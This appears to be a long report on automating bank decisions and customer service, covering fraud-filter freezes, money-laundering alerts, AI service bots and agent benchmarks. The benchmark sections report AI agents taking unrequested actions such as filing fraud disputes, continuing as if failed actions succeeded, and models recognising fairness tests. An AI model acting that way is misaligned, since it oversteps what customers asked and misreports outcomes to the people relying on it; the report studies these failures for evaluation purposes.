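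A freeze was much worse than a refused refund because the cardholder could not reach the benefits already in the account and the bank would not accept new ones. Someone who had reported a $300 theft could therefore also lose all her income.

The bank used the filter to reject about 188,000 reports from people the CFPB classed as wrongly refused. Many came from California, where tens of thousands of cardholders were affected. Some people went months without their benefits, and the CFPB found cases of missed phone and utility bills, eviction, foreclosure and car repossession.

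Management's decision was more to blame than the software. The CFPB concluded that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would sometimes be wrong. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that finding fraud properly would require a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". The bank had to respond to fraud against unemployment programs in 2020, but it could have used the filter to decide which claims to investigate first instead of refusing claims because it had too few investigators.

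From October 4 to December 2, 2020, the system also failed to freeze flagged accounts as intended. When the bank noticed, it froze most of them at once, on about December 17. Some cardholders lost access to their money in the week before Christmas because of a report they had made in October.

### Asking a person for help

Cardholders could report a theft only by phone. The bank had advertised 24-hour help, but the team that could accept a report closed at night and on Sundays. Through September 2020 it had fewer than 300 agents for the whole country. The average wait was nearly two hours in May and June and over an hour from September to November. Agents dropped calls, transferred people back and forth and sometimes gave them wrong information.

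In California, the letter refusing a claim did not mention that the bank had also frozen the account. From December 2020, the bank sent a second letter about the freeze several days after it took effect, but some people never got one. People who called were sometimes told that the state had ordered the freeze, when it was the bank's decision.

Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's Employment Development Department to unfreeze an account. In August 2020, the department answered and resolved 1% of its calls. Bank staff had met the department's officials dozens of times that summer, but the bank did not tell them about the filter before starting to use it.

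The bank made exceptions only for people whose complaints of hardship reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. Flagged cardholders, whom the filter had all treated alike, therefore had very unequal access to a human remedy. A bank that reviews decisions on request should count how many customers actually reach a reviewer, because those who do may be the best connected rather than the worst affected.

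In March 2021 the bank replaced the freezes with blocks, which cardholders could lift by proving their identity directly to the bank. It kept refusing refunds based on the filter alone until June 8.

### Testing the filter first

Before launch, the bank could have tested the filter on more than 11,000 reports from California that it had already investigated and paid with a permanent refund. Instead, it ran the filter over these cases and took the money back whenever the filter disagreed with the earlier decision. It could have treated those disagreements as a warning and had an experienced investigator review a few hundred of the files. Some of the original decisions may have been too generous, but the review would have shown how often the filter was wrong. Until at least December 2021, the bank corrected these reversals only for people who asked.

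Reviewing a sample of claims after launch would also have exposed the problem quickly, probably in the first week, if the reviewers had investigated each claim from scratch. Checking whether the filter had applied its three rules correctly would not have revealed it, because the filter generally followed them. Sampling also does not help if managers already know that the tool refuses valid claims and are willing to accept that.

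Prior approval would have prevented most of the harm, because it is roughly what the bank had before September, but it would have required many more investigators. It would have been cheaper to let the filter hold the refund while a person investigated, and leave the cardholder's other benefits available.

In July 2022 the CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million, and the OCC (2022) fined it another $125 million. According to the law firm Orrick (2022), the OCC found that the bank had failed to establish effective risk management for the program. The bank also had to pay cardholders compensation, which the CFPB expected to total hundreds of millions of dollars. The compensation includes the disputed payments, a lump sum for the time without access, and an individual review for people who could show larger losses. Bank of America agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying its findings.

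Under the order, the bank may no longer refuse a claim or freeze an account linked to these cards solely because of an automated fraud filter, and it must consider all the relevant information. The ban applies only to this bank and this product. It doesn't forbid automated flags or specify how much human review a decision needs before it is no longer based "solely" on the filter.

### One money-laundering alert

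Banks face similar choices when they screen for money laundering. For example, the borrower with the car loan might receive money from a relative abroad to help with her payments. Monitoring software compares each transfer with rules and past patterns, and this one triggers an alert because it is larger than usual and comes from a country the bank considers risky. Banks were running these checks without human involvement long before AI agents existed.

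An analyst then triages the alert and closes it if she finds an obvious innocent explanation. If not, an investigator reviews the account history, researches the sender and may ask the customer about the money. If the transfer still looks suspicious, the bank drafts a suspicious activity report, which gives the authorities the facts and the reasons for suspicion. The bank must also decide what to do with the account, which it can leave open even if it files a report.

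The table shows how a bank could divide the work on this alert. It uses Mills's definition of L3, in which the AI recommends and a person decides.

| Step | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | AI recommends closing the alert, and an analyst decides | AI closes clear cases and escalates the rest | AI closes or escalates every alert |
| Investigation | AI gathers the history and suggests lines of inquiry | AI completes the inquiry and asks for help if stuck | AI completes the inquiry |
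| Report | AI offers a draft, and an investigator decides what to report | AI prepares the report, and an officer approves it | AI files the report |
| Account | AI sets out the options, and an officer chooses | AI proposes a freeze or closure, and an officer approves it | AI freezes or closes within preset limits |

The biggest change at L4 is that nobody approves the alerts the AI closes, which are the great majority of alerts in a typical bank. An officer still approves the report and the freeze.

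Mills found that firms mostly kept humans in the loop but were already introducing uses with greater autonomy. He expects that many could have AI in almost every function, including compliance, by 2030. The Bank of England's 2026 survey figures on agents' autonomy cover all kinds of work, so they do not show how many banks let an agent close a money-laundering alert.

The argument for more autonomy is speed. Mills expects AI to make fraud faster, cheaper and more persuasive, and argues that defenses must improve at least as quickly. This is a strong argument for letting AI detect and hold a suspicious payment within seconds, but a weaker one for autonomy in the later steps, because investigating money that has already moved usually takes days or weeks.

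### Who signs the report

In the UK, bank staff pass their suspicions to the bank's nominated officer, often called the money laundering reporting officer, who decides whether to report to the National Crime Agency. The officer is responsible for that decision even if an AI drafts the entire report, and can commit a criminal offence by failing to report when the law requires it.

In the US, the bank must designate someone to run its anti-money-laundering program day to day. It files the report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury, and normally has 30 days to do so after detecting the facts that call for one. That leaves time for a person to read each report, which is little work compared with the investigation behind it.

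An officer's signature is a useful check only if she reads the drafts carefully. If she receives 200 fluent drafts a day, she may check the grammar and dates but miss that the "unknown sender" is the customer's brother. She also sees only the cases that the AI selected for reporting. If she answers for the bank's reports, she needs to review some of the alerts it closed too.

In both countries, the law restricts what a bank may tell a customer about a report, to avoid warning criminals. If our borrower asks why her account is frozen, the bank may be unable to give her the real reason, and she can't correct a mistake about her brother that she doesn't know about. Review on request is therefore a much weaker safeguard in money laundering cases than for a refused payment plan, so the bank has to catch more of the errors before it acts.

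### Wrongly closed or wrongly frozen

If an analyst or an AI wrongly closes an alert, a criminal keeps using the account. The money may come from scam victims who will never recover it, and the bank may face a fine if it has missed a long series of such payments. But the bank can often correct a single mistake, unless the money was about to leave, because it keeps its records and goes on monitoring the account, so a later transfer can raise a new alert.

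A wrongly frozen account harms an innocent customer immediately. From at least 2011 to October 2016, an automated system at Wells Fargo flagged accounts with suspected fraudulent deposits for employees to review. The bank typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts, for at least two weeks on average. This affected more than a million customers. The CFPB reported over $160 million in compensation, with a minimum of $150 for each customer or group of joint owners. That minimum is a rough remedy and doesn't measure the harm to a family of two weeks without money.

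Employees reviewed those flags, which weakens the argument for treating human approval as the main protection. Some of the suspicions were presumably correct. The bank's mistake was its practice of freezing everything over one doubtful deposit, and an employee who followed that practice would have approved the freeze. Human approval rarely catches a bad policy, though it can catch a case that doesn't fit the policy. The CFPB ordered the bank to hold only the suspect deposit, or use another measure short of a full freeze, whenever that was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud.

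How much money a bank freezes matters as much as who approves the freeze. Suppose a bank gets alerts on 1,000 customers and 50 involve real crime. If it freezes every account, 950 innocent customers lose access to their money and may be unable to pay their rent. If it holds only the suspicious transfers, each of them has one delayed payment, which may still hurt, but they can use the rest of their money. An automatic hold should therefore cover only the suspicious transfer, and an investigator should approve anything wider.

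Closing alerts needs a different safeguard because a customer with a frozen account will usually try to complain, but a money launderer whose alert the bank has closed will not. If an agent learns to treat every regular transfer between relatives as harmless, it will repeat the mistake each time, and criminals can find this gap by trying small amounts first. Before a bank lets an agent close alerts alone, it should test the agent on past cases that turned out to be laundering. Afterwards, investigators should keep reworking some of its closed alerts from the original records before reading the agent's explanation.

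## Customer service handed to AI: Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

A customer who wants a bank to reconsider a decision usually has to go through customer service, which banks are also automating. Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's largest lender, announced 45 job cuts after introducing an AI voice bot in 2025, then reversed the cuts within a month. Klarna, a Swedish payments company and bank, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 people, but a year later the company planned to hire more human agents. Both companies have since expanded their use of AI.

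### The voice bot and the 45 jobs

CBA put a voice bot on its line for incoming calls in June 2025. The bot identified the reason for each call and passed the call to a specialist where needed, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank said automating simple queries would free staff for queries that "need empathy and experience". The bot had little autonomy, but whether a caller reached a person now depended partly on how accurately it identified her request.

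In late July, Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because of its AI customer service bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank confirmed the 45 cuts to Reuters (2025). It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reported that, according to union members, calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

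On August 21 the bank reversed the job cuts. It said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. The bank apologized and let the 45 employees stay, move to another job at the bank or leave with a payment. The Finance Sector Union said in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that management had admitted not properly considering that the increase in calls would last for months.

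Both sides could have been right about the calls, since the bot might have taken 2,000 calls a week off the staff while demand rose by more than that for other reasons. But Microsoft, which helped CBA rebuild its customer service systems, says the contact center handles 50,000 phone calls a day, so the claimed reduction was less than 1% of the total. If an average call took ten minutes, 2,000 calls would amount to about 330 hours of work a week, or roughly nine full-time jobs. That is far too few to explain 45 job cuts, though the bank may have expected the bot to improve or had other reasons for the cuts.

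One of the 45, Kathryn Sullivan, had worked for the bank for 25 years and had helped test a chatbot's answers, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. She decided not to return, so the bank lost someone who knew what customers ask and had seen how the chatbot responded.

### Larger cuts in 2026

A year later, CBA had cut far more customer service work, mostly outside Australia. *Thousands of customer service workers face the axe as AI takes over* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in the Los Angeles Times in July, reported that hundreds of people had gone from the bank's chat support line as AI took over. Many were contractors at a call center outside Johannesburg. One person familiar with the work put the savings at tens of millions of dollars a year. The bank said it had added more than 140 jobs at its Australian call centers in the previous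 six months. That would fit a shift from simple chats to harder calls, but the bank's figure doesn't show what the new staff do.

The bank's newer software also does more than the 2025 bot. Microsoft reports that the platform handles over two million conversations a month by voice and message, and that in May 2026 about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions were resolved without leaving the messaging channel. That percentage measures containment, so a customer who believed a wrong answer or gave up could count as resolved. It also doesn't measure whether the software answers the same question consistently, which requires separate tests.

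CBA's chief executive, Matt Comyn, has stopped suggesting that jobs are safe. In May 2026 he wrote that "some work will be done by smaller teams," according to The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*. Murdoch and Thomas report in *CBA chief Matt Comyn says Australia must retain economic value of AI* that by October the bank had given selected customers an AI chat in its app with access to their banking details. The bank says its new Companion assistant does not give credit assistance on regulated products or make decisions on customers' behalf (CommBank, 2026). A borrower could ask Companion about her account but would presumably need to go elsewhere for a payment pause.

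### Klarna's assistant

Klarna launched its assistant, which uses OpenAI's models, in early 2024 and published results after a month. According to the announcement, carried by FF News as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. It worked around the clock in more than 35 languages. Customers resolved their requests in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Satisfaction scores were on par with those for human agents. Direct Selling News reported that customers could still choose a person.

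Klarna was therefore measuring more than cost and speed, but its published results did not separate simple requests from hard ones. If the assistant mostly answered simple questions and human agents handled the rest, equal satisfaction scores would overstate the assistant's performance relative to theirs. An average can also hide dissatisfaction among the customers who matter most here. If 95 of every 100 customers ask about a refund and 90% of them are satisfied, while the other five dispute a debt they don't owe and none of them is satisfied, the overall score is still about 86%.

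In 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company would bring on more human agents without abandoning its AI strategy. ITPro reports that he envisaged AI providing basic support and human staff providing a premium service. *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, from the investor-research site Sacra, describes a plan to recruit Klarna customers as agents who would log in when demand rose. Paid human support might suit shoppers, but it would be a bad arrangement in collections, because borrowers who can't pay an instalment are the least able to pay for it.

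The return to human agents was limited. Siemiatkowski said in Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025) that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees and had saved $60 million. He also said hiring was not the right approach for the company at that point. Klarna reported that its headcount across all departments had fallen 49% since late 2022.

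The savings appear to have lasted. Klarna spent $54 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $53 million a year earlier, while active customers grew 7% to 122 million (Klarna, 2026). The quarterly cost per active customer fell from about 46 cents to 44 cents. Klarna's results announcement included no figures for satisfaction, complaints or disputes, so it is hard to tell whether customers with difficult problems are better off than they were in 2024.

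### Shorter waits and open lines at night

Automation can also make it easier to reach a person. CommBank (2024) said that AI-powered messaging in its app had helped cut call center waits by 40% over a financial year. At Commerzbank in Germany, an AI agent called Ava handles more than 30,000 conversations a month at any hour and resolves 75% of requests by itself, according to Microsoft's *Commerzbank AG fuels 30,000 monthly conversations with Foundry Agent Service* (2025). These are the companies' own figures, and Microsoft sells the software. But a borrower who works shifts can benefit from checking at midnight whether her payment has arrived, whereas Bank of America's fraud line closed at night during the 2020 benefit freezes.

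Southern Cross Credit Union, a much smaller lender in Australia, is a more convincing example because its bot does so little. After average waits grew from under two minutes to nearly eight, the credit union introduced a voice agent that identifies callers and reads out their account balance. The agent now takes 7% of all calls, according to iTnews' *Southern Cross Credit Union asks AI agent to handle account balance requests*. Customers lose nothing, because an employee would read out the same number from the same system. When staff are close to their limit, removing 7% of calls can shorten the queue by much more than 7%, although iTnews did not report the new average wait.

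### Fewer calls, harder calls

Banks get into trouble when they assume that work falls in proportion to the number of calls. A call center might get 1,000 calls a day, of which 800 are simple and take four minutes each, and 200 are difficult and take 20. That is 120 hours of work, enough for 20 people who each spend six hours a day on the phone. If a bot takes over all the simple calls, staff have 80% fewer calls but only 44% less work, and the bank still needs about 11 people. If it also cuts staff by 80%, the remaining four can answer only 72 of the 200 difficult calls each day.

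Brink's Home Security, a US alarm company, seems to have allowed for this. The Los Angeles Times reported that after AI reduced its calls by about two-thirds, the company cut its call center workforce by half, from about 800 to 400, mostly by not replacing people who left.

Some weeks are also worse than the average, because difficult calls tend to arrive together, for example after a wave of scams or a failed payment run. Murdoch and Thomas note that Australia's central bank raised interest rates in September 2026, for the fourth time that year. A rise like that can push many borrowers into difficulty in the same month. A call center with 11 people and 67 hours of difficult work has no spare capacity. If the bot also breaks down, the 800 simple calls come back and the same 11 people have to do the work of 20.

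The bank can hire again, but that takes months, and the new staff will lack experience. Many call center employees learn the job on simple calls. If software answers all of those, a new employee's first call may come from someone who has just lost her savings to a scammer. A bank that relies on human review at a customer's request can therefore lose that safeguard without changing any rule if nobody experienced is free to answer, even where the law gives customers a right to reach a person.

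### Customers stuck with a chatbot

US bank customers were complaining about automated customer service well before the current generation of AI. The CFPB's 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance* estimated that 37% of the US population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The ten largest commercial banks all had one. Much of the industry used simple programs that chose preset answers by keyword or menu, although some banks were starting to try language models.

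The CFPB found that chatbots could help with basic questions, but that some customers with other problems got stuck in "doom loops" of repeated, useless answers. One person received a debt collection notice for money she said she did not owe. The company's chat kept telling her to log in, which she couldn't do because she had no account. Another customer got stuck in a similar loop with a virtual assistant while trying to make a credit card payment due that day, and he expected a late fee. Others could not type into a frozen chatbot and found no phone number for reaching a person.

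These complaints are customers' own versions of events, and they do not show how often chatbots failed, because people who got a quick answer had no reason to complain. Language models also understand free text far better than keyword programs did. But that would not have helped the woman without an account, because the company had designed its chat for account holders. The CFPB also warned that a chatbot may not recognize a dispute unless the customer uses particular words. For a bank, this can be a legal problem as well as a service problem, since a dispute may start a deadline for investigating it.

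### When the bot gives a wrong answer

A customer may also act on a clear answer from a bot and later learn that it was wrong. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

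In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot's statements accurate, and a customer had reasonably relied on them and lost money. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

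The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but its reasoning would fit a bank whose bot wrongly tells a borrower that she can skip an instalment without a fee. Moffatt reached an Air Canada representative, who admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it, but the airline still did not pay the refund. Reaching an employee helps a customer little if the employee can see the mistake but can't correct its consequences. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which a customer who heard it from a voice bot would not have.

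### What a handover needs

A bank needs to decide in advance when the software should bring in a person. CBA's system sorts requests by what the customer wants, according to Microsoft. AI answers straightforward questions, while a fraud dispute follows a fixed sequence of steps. Sensitive conversations go to a specialist, and Rachel Round, who runs self-service at the bank, says the bank expects a person to be involved when a customer's language suggests vulnerability. This design is sensible but, like any review by exception, it depends on the software detecting which cases need a person. The bank should also hand over whenever a customer asks for a person, disputes a debt, fails the login or repeats a question, since software can detect all of these without judging the customer's state of mind.

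The employee who takes over needs the history of the case. CBA's system passes on the full context, and an AI assistant summarizes the conversation and suggests replies. Summaries save time, but the employee should be able to open the original transcript or recording, because a summary might read "customer asked about payment options" when the bot had promised the customer a pause in payments. The employee also needs the authority to honor that promise or restore the customer to the position she would have been in without it.

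A bank should have enough staff to cover the hours of difficult work in a bad month. According to the union, CBA's mistake in 2025 was to treat a long rise in calls as a short one. A bank could keep its existing staff for several months after a bot goes live and track how long customers wait for a person, how many hang up and how many call again about the same problem. It could also train employees from other departments to help during a surge. On-demand agents like those Sacra describes might answer shoppers' questions, but a bank would be unwise to let them settle terms with a borrower in arrears unless they had the same training and powers as its own staff.

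Finally, the bank needs a phone line that works when the AI is down, with a basic menu that can put urgent calls first, such as those about a stolen card or a frozen account. An outage at a shared supplier could lead customers of several banks to call at once. The bank can test the line by switching the bot off for an hour on an ordinary weekday. It should automatically cancel the late fee for anyone who tried to pay on time and couldn't get through, because asking for a refund would mean joining the same queue.

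## Same request, different answer: testing service agents for consistency

Researchers test whether an AI agent treats customers with the same problem consistently by repeating a request many times and counting how often the agent handles it correctly. By late 2026, the best models still failed about half the tasks in a leading test of bank customer service, and some models with respectable average scores were unreliable when given the same request again.

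### A simulated customer and a written policy

The best-known test of this kind is *τ-bench* (tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents. *τ-bench* gives an agent a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing records. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items from the same order. The shop allows either the return or the exchange, but not both, and she prefers whichever saves her more money. At the end, a program compares the shop's records with the one correct result and checks that the agent gave the customer the information she asked for.

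The scoring checks only that result, however the agent reaches it, so it is quick and objective but misses things a bank would care about. For example, an agent can still pass if it processes a return without asking the customer to confirm it, even though the policy requires confirmation.

In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, completed 61% of the 115 retail tasks and 35% of the 50 airline tasks. Yao and colleagues reviewed 36 of its retail failures. In more than half, the agent entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it made the wrong decision. For example, it exchanged one item immediately when the policy allowed only one exchange per order, so the customer could not exchange the second. In the rest, it handled only part of the request.

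τ-bench also tested GPT-4o without the written policy. GPT-4o's retail score fell only from 61% to 57%, so it had mostly been relying on common sense. Its airline score fell from 33% to 11%, because an airline's baggage rules are hard to guess. A bank's rules on who qualifies for a payment pause are also hard to guess.

Those scores are out of date. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models routinely pass 80% of the retail and airline tasks, and of the telecom tasks added in 2025. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), much as a real customer has to restart her own phone. Systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* reports that the version released in March 2026 corrected faulty tasks and added voice calls and banking tasks.

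### Scores on banking tasks

The banking version in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) has 97 tasks at a fictional financial company with 698 internal documents. The documents cover products, procedures and some of the tools, and the agent cannot use those tools until it finds them in the documents. An average task requires information from about 19 documents and nearly ten tool calls.

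In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically refuses a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the agent needs to handle the limit request first, but many agents took the requests in the order she made them. In another task, a customer falsely says that the bank has approved all her disputes and asks for the money. The system shows that one dispute is still under review, but many agents paid without checking, so she got money that an honest customer in the same position would have had to wait for.

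| Period | Model | Success on one attempt | Success on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Late 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | not published |

The first two rows come from Sierra and the third from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, where Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 score within a point of the leader. Artificial Analysis runs the test in its own way, so the table shows only roughly the pace of improvement. With a different search method, GPT-5.2 succeeded on all four attempts at 13.4% of tasks.

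When Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score rose only to 39.7%, so better search would not have been enough. Mistakes by the simulated customer were not the main problem either, since reviewers found serious ones in only 4 of 194 conversations.

The tasks are deliberately harder than what most customers want, such as a balance, so a score of 51% does not mean that an agent would mishandle half of a bank's calls. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026), sixteen systems scored between 64% and 84% on 555 tasks involving customer records in nine areas of business. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its overall index with a broader one. On the new test, GPT-6 Astra met every objective without taking a forbidden action in 41.6% of 657 business workflows. More specialized tests are also appearing, including *Bank-World* (2026),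 which covers banking workflows, and *FraudBench* (Shi et al., 2026), in which fraudsters contact a fictional bank whose agent can change contact details, transfer money and unfreeze cards.

### Eight successes in a row

Yao and colleagues also introduced a consistency measure called pass^k ("pass hat k"). It is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* separate attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. For a bank, pass^8 is roughly the chance that eight customers with the same request all get the right result.

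To estimate it, testers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They then work out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts contains only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. If an agent succeeds on three of four attempts, three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so its estimated pass^2 on that task is 3/6, or 50%.

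Three agents can all have an average success rate of 90% and still differ greatly in consistency:

| How the agent succeeds | Average | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% |
| Always on half the tasks, 80% of the time on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| Always on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

The first figure is 0.9 to the eighth power. The second is the average of 100% and 17%, where 17% is 0.8 to the eighth power.

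Suppose each agent handles 1,000 requests a day, spread evenly over the tasks, and makes 100 mistakes. The first agent's mistakes could occur on any task, so staff who approve half of its actions in advance will see about 50 of them, whichever half they choose. The second agent makes all its mistakes on half the tasks, so staff can see all 100 with the same amount of work by approving only its actions on those tasks. The third agent fails every time on one kind of request. This is a systematic error, like the one in Wells Fargo's mortgage tool, and the bank should stop giving the agent those requests.

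So the bank needs the results for each task as well as the overall pass^k. Requests that the agent handles consistently well, and where a mistake would be easy to undo, are good candidates for L5, which requires no prior approval. If results vary, the bank can require approval before the agent acts. If the agent almost always fails, a person should do the job, since approving or correcting every draft may take longer than doing the work directly.

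### Twenty attempts at 507 tasks

Real agents also differ in how consistently they succeed. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Microsoft, had 18 models attempt each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts, and it succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of the tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded on 57.4% of attempts, but all 20 times on only 17.6% of the tasks.

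Opus 5 succeeded about 36% of the time on the tasks it failed at least once. A bank with these results could leave nearly half the tasks to Opus 5 and keep people in charge of the rest. It could leave only about one task in six to Kimi-K3.

Twenty successes are weak evidence for a bank with thousands of customers. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of getting through 20 attempts without a mistake. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the bank would need about 300 attempts without a failure. Running that many tests is practical for a common request, such as a one-month payment pause, but hardly for every unusual one.

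The 104 bank tasks in this test were IT requests from a bank's own employees, such as access to an application, so the figures do not directly measure customer service. The simulated users were also cooperative and patient. Borrowers in arrears may misremember dates, change their minds or get angry, so scores in real use could be lower.

Most failures began when a tool returned an error or a search found nothing. The agent did not recover and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. In a bank, an agent could tell a borrower that her payment pause was in place when the system had rejected it. The conversation would look polite and successful to an employee who read only the transcript, so reviews of sampled conversations have to include the account records.

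### The same application under different names

Repeating a request shows how much an agent's answers vary by chance. Researchers test whether the answers depend on who is asking by changing only the customer's name or stated group in an application.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in lending, hiring and medical triage. For lending, they put 40 names on each of 12 consumer credit files, choosing the names to suggest a race and a gender. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, approved or refused them, or ranked four at a time. Across 40,726 requests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Ratings of Black applicants were about 0.05 points higher, which was too small a difference to be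 reliable after that correction.

Vohra and Ravikiran note that their lending test could have missed a ranking penalty smaller than about 0.13 of a position. When the four applications were identical apart from the names, the models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, and they always ranked the applicants equally. The useful ranking results therefore came from disguised tests, in which the applicants also differed in quality.

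The order of the list mattered at least as much as any name, and the applicant listed first gained about 0.11 of a position. If a bank asks a model to rank hardship cases by urgency, the case listed first may get an advantage. The bank can have the model rank the list several times, shuffling it each time, or judge each case separately.

Older studies disagree. According to Vohra and Ravikiran, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) found favoritism toward women and minorities, while other studies with a similar design found penalties against minority applicants. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), models acting as loan officers recommended mortgage rates for applicants whose race was stated. In one simple version of the test, the recommended rate differed by race in 51% of cases. The gaps generally became smaller and rarer, but did not disappear,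 when the prompt included more financial information, such as the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. Giving the model the full file is therefore an easy but partial remedy.

A model's fair answers may not last, either. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a racially associated name, and found fair outputs but bias inside the model. If that bias remains, a new prompt or version might bring it out.

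A customer's name also reveals much less about her than the dialect, spelling and grammar of her messages to the bank. Vohra and Ravikiran did not test these, but they cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models responded more favorably to an explicit mention of a group than to the same information conveyed indirectly. Their good result for names is therefore only mildly reassuring about how a model would treat a borrower in a chat.

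A bank could combine the two kinds of test by having simulated customers make the same request in different dialects and with different levels of fluency, then comparing what the agent offers. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, a version of τ-bench that varies the customer's persona in this way, though it covers shops, airlines, telecom and telehealth instead of banks. If the agent approves about half of all requests, detecting a gap of two percentage points between two groups' approval rates takes roughly 10,000 conversations per group. A large gap would take far fewer.

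### When the supplier updates the model

All these results apply to a particular version of a model, and suppliers release new versions every few months. Li and colleagues' scores show how far performance on the same tasks can move:

| Model | All 507 tasks | Car insurance tasks | Bank IT tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 62.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 65.3% | 59.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
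| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 8.3% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 65.8% | 70.6% |

Moving from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 would have doubled a company's success rate. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra would have lowered it by seven points overall and by 16 on car insurance, even though Astra ranked first in Artificial Analysis's test of business workflows. Li and colleagues ran the models at a medium reasoning setting. Astra might have done better at a higher one, but the results still apply to a bank that pays for the medium setting.

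Sierra found that models' behavior changed between versions, as well as their scores. GPT-5.5 searched the bank's documents about nine times per task, compared with 19 for GPT-5.2, and still got more tasks right. Some models carried out the customer's request but also took actions the customer had not asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only wanted a new card. Claude Opus 4.6 was more prone to this than Opus 4.7. For a bank, an update that made this behavior more common could lead to thousands of unwanted disputes.

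An update that improves the average success rate can still harm some customers. If a new version fixes 5% of requests and breaks another 3%, the success rate rises by two points, but 30 of every 1,000 customers get a wrong answer to a question the old version got right. The bank can find these cases only by running each request many times on both versions and comparing the results request by request.

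This is harder when a supplier owns the model, as is often the case. The bank's contract should let it stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one. If the supplier changes the model without allowing this, the bank should move the affected decisions from L5 back to L4 and have staff approve them until it has tested the new version.

### Employees disagree too

Comparing an AI agent with a perfectly consistent employee would be unfair, because employees are inconsistent too. The Chinese lender's junior callers collected less than their colleagues at first, and Bank of America's phone agents sometimes gave out wrong information.

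People give different answers even when they apply a written rule to the same text. Li and colleagues asked two people to check 120 messages from their simulated customers for invented facts. The two had practiced on 40 messages and discussed their disagreements, but still gave different answers on 6 of the 120. They were researchers with a clear rule and no customer waiting, so a loan officer deciding whether a drop in income is "temporary" could easily be less consistent.

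A bank can measure consistency by giving the same 50 anonymized hardship cases to ten officers, who each decide alone, and running the agent ten times on the same cases. If two officers disagree on 15% of the cases and two runs of the agent disagree on 5%, the agent is more consistent. It could still be worse if it gives the same unsuitable plan every time, so the bank also needs an expert panel to agree on the right answers.

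If one of ten officers is unusually strict, that affects about a tenth of the borrowers, and a colleague may notice. A similar fault in an AI agent can affect every borrower at once. But the bank can change the agent's instructions overnight and repeat the test the next morning, which it can't do with ten officers who remember the cases.

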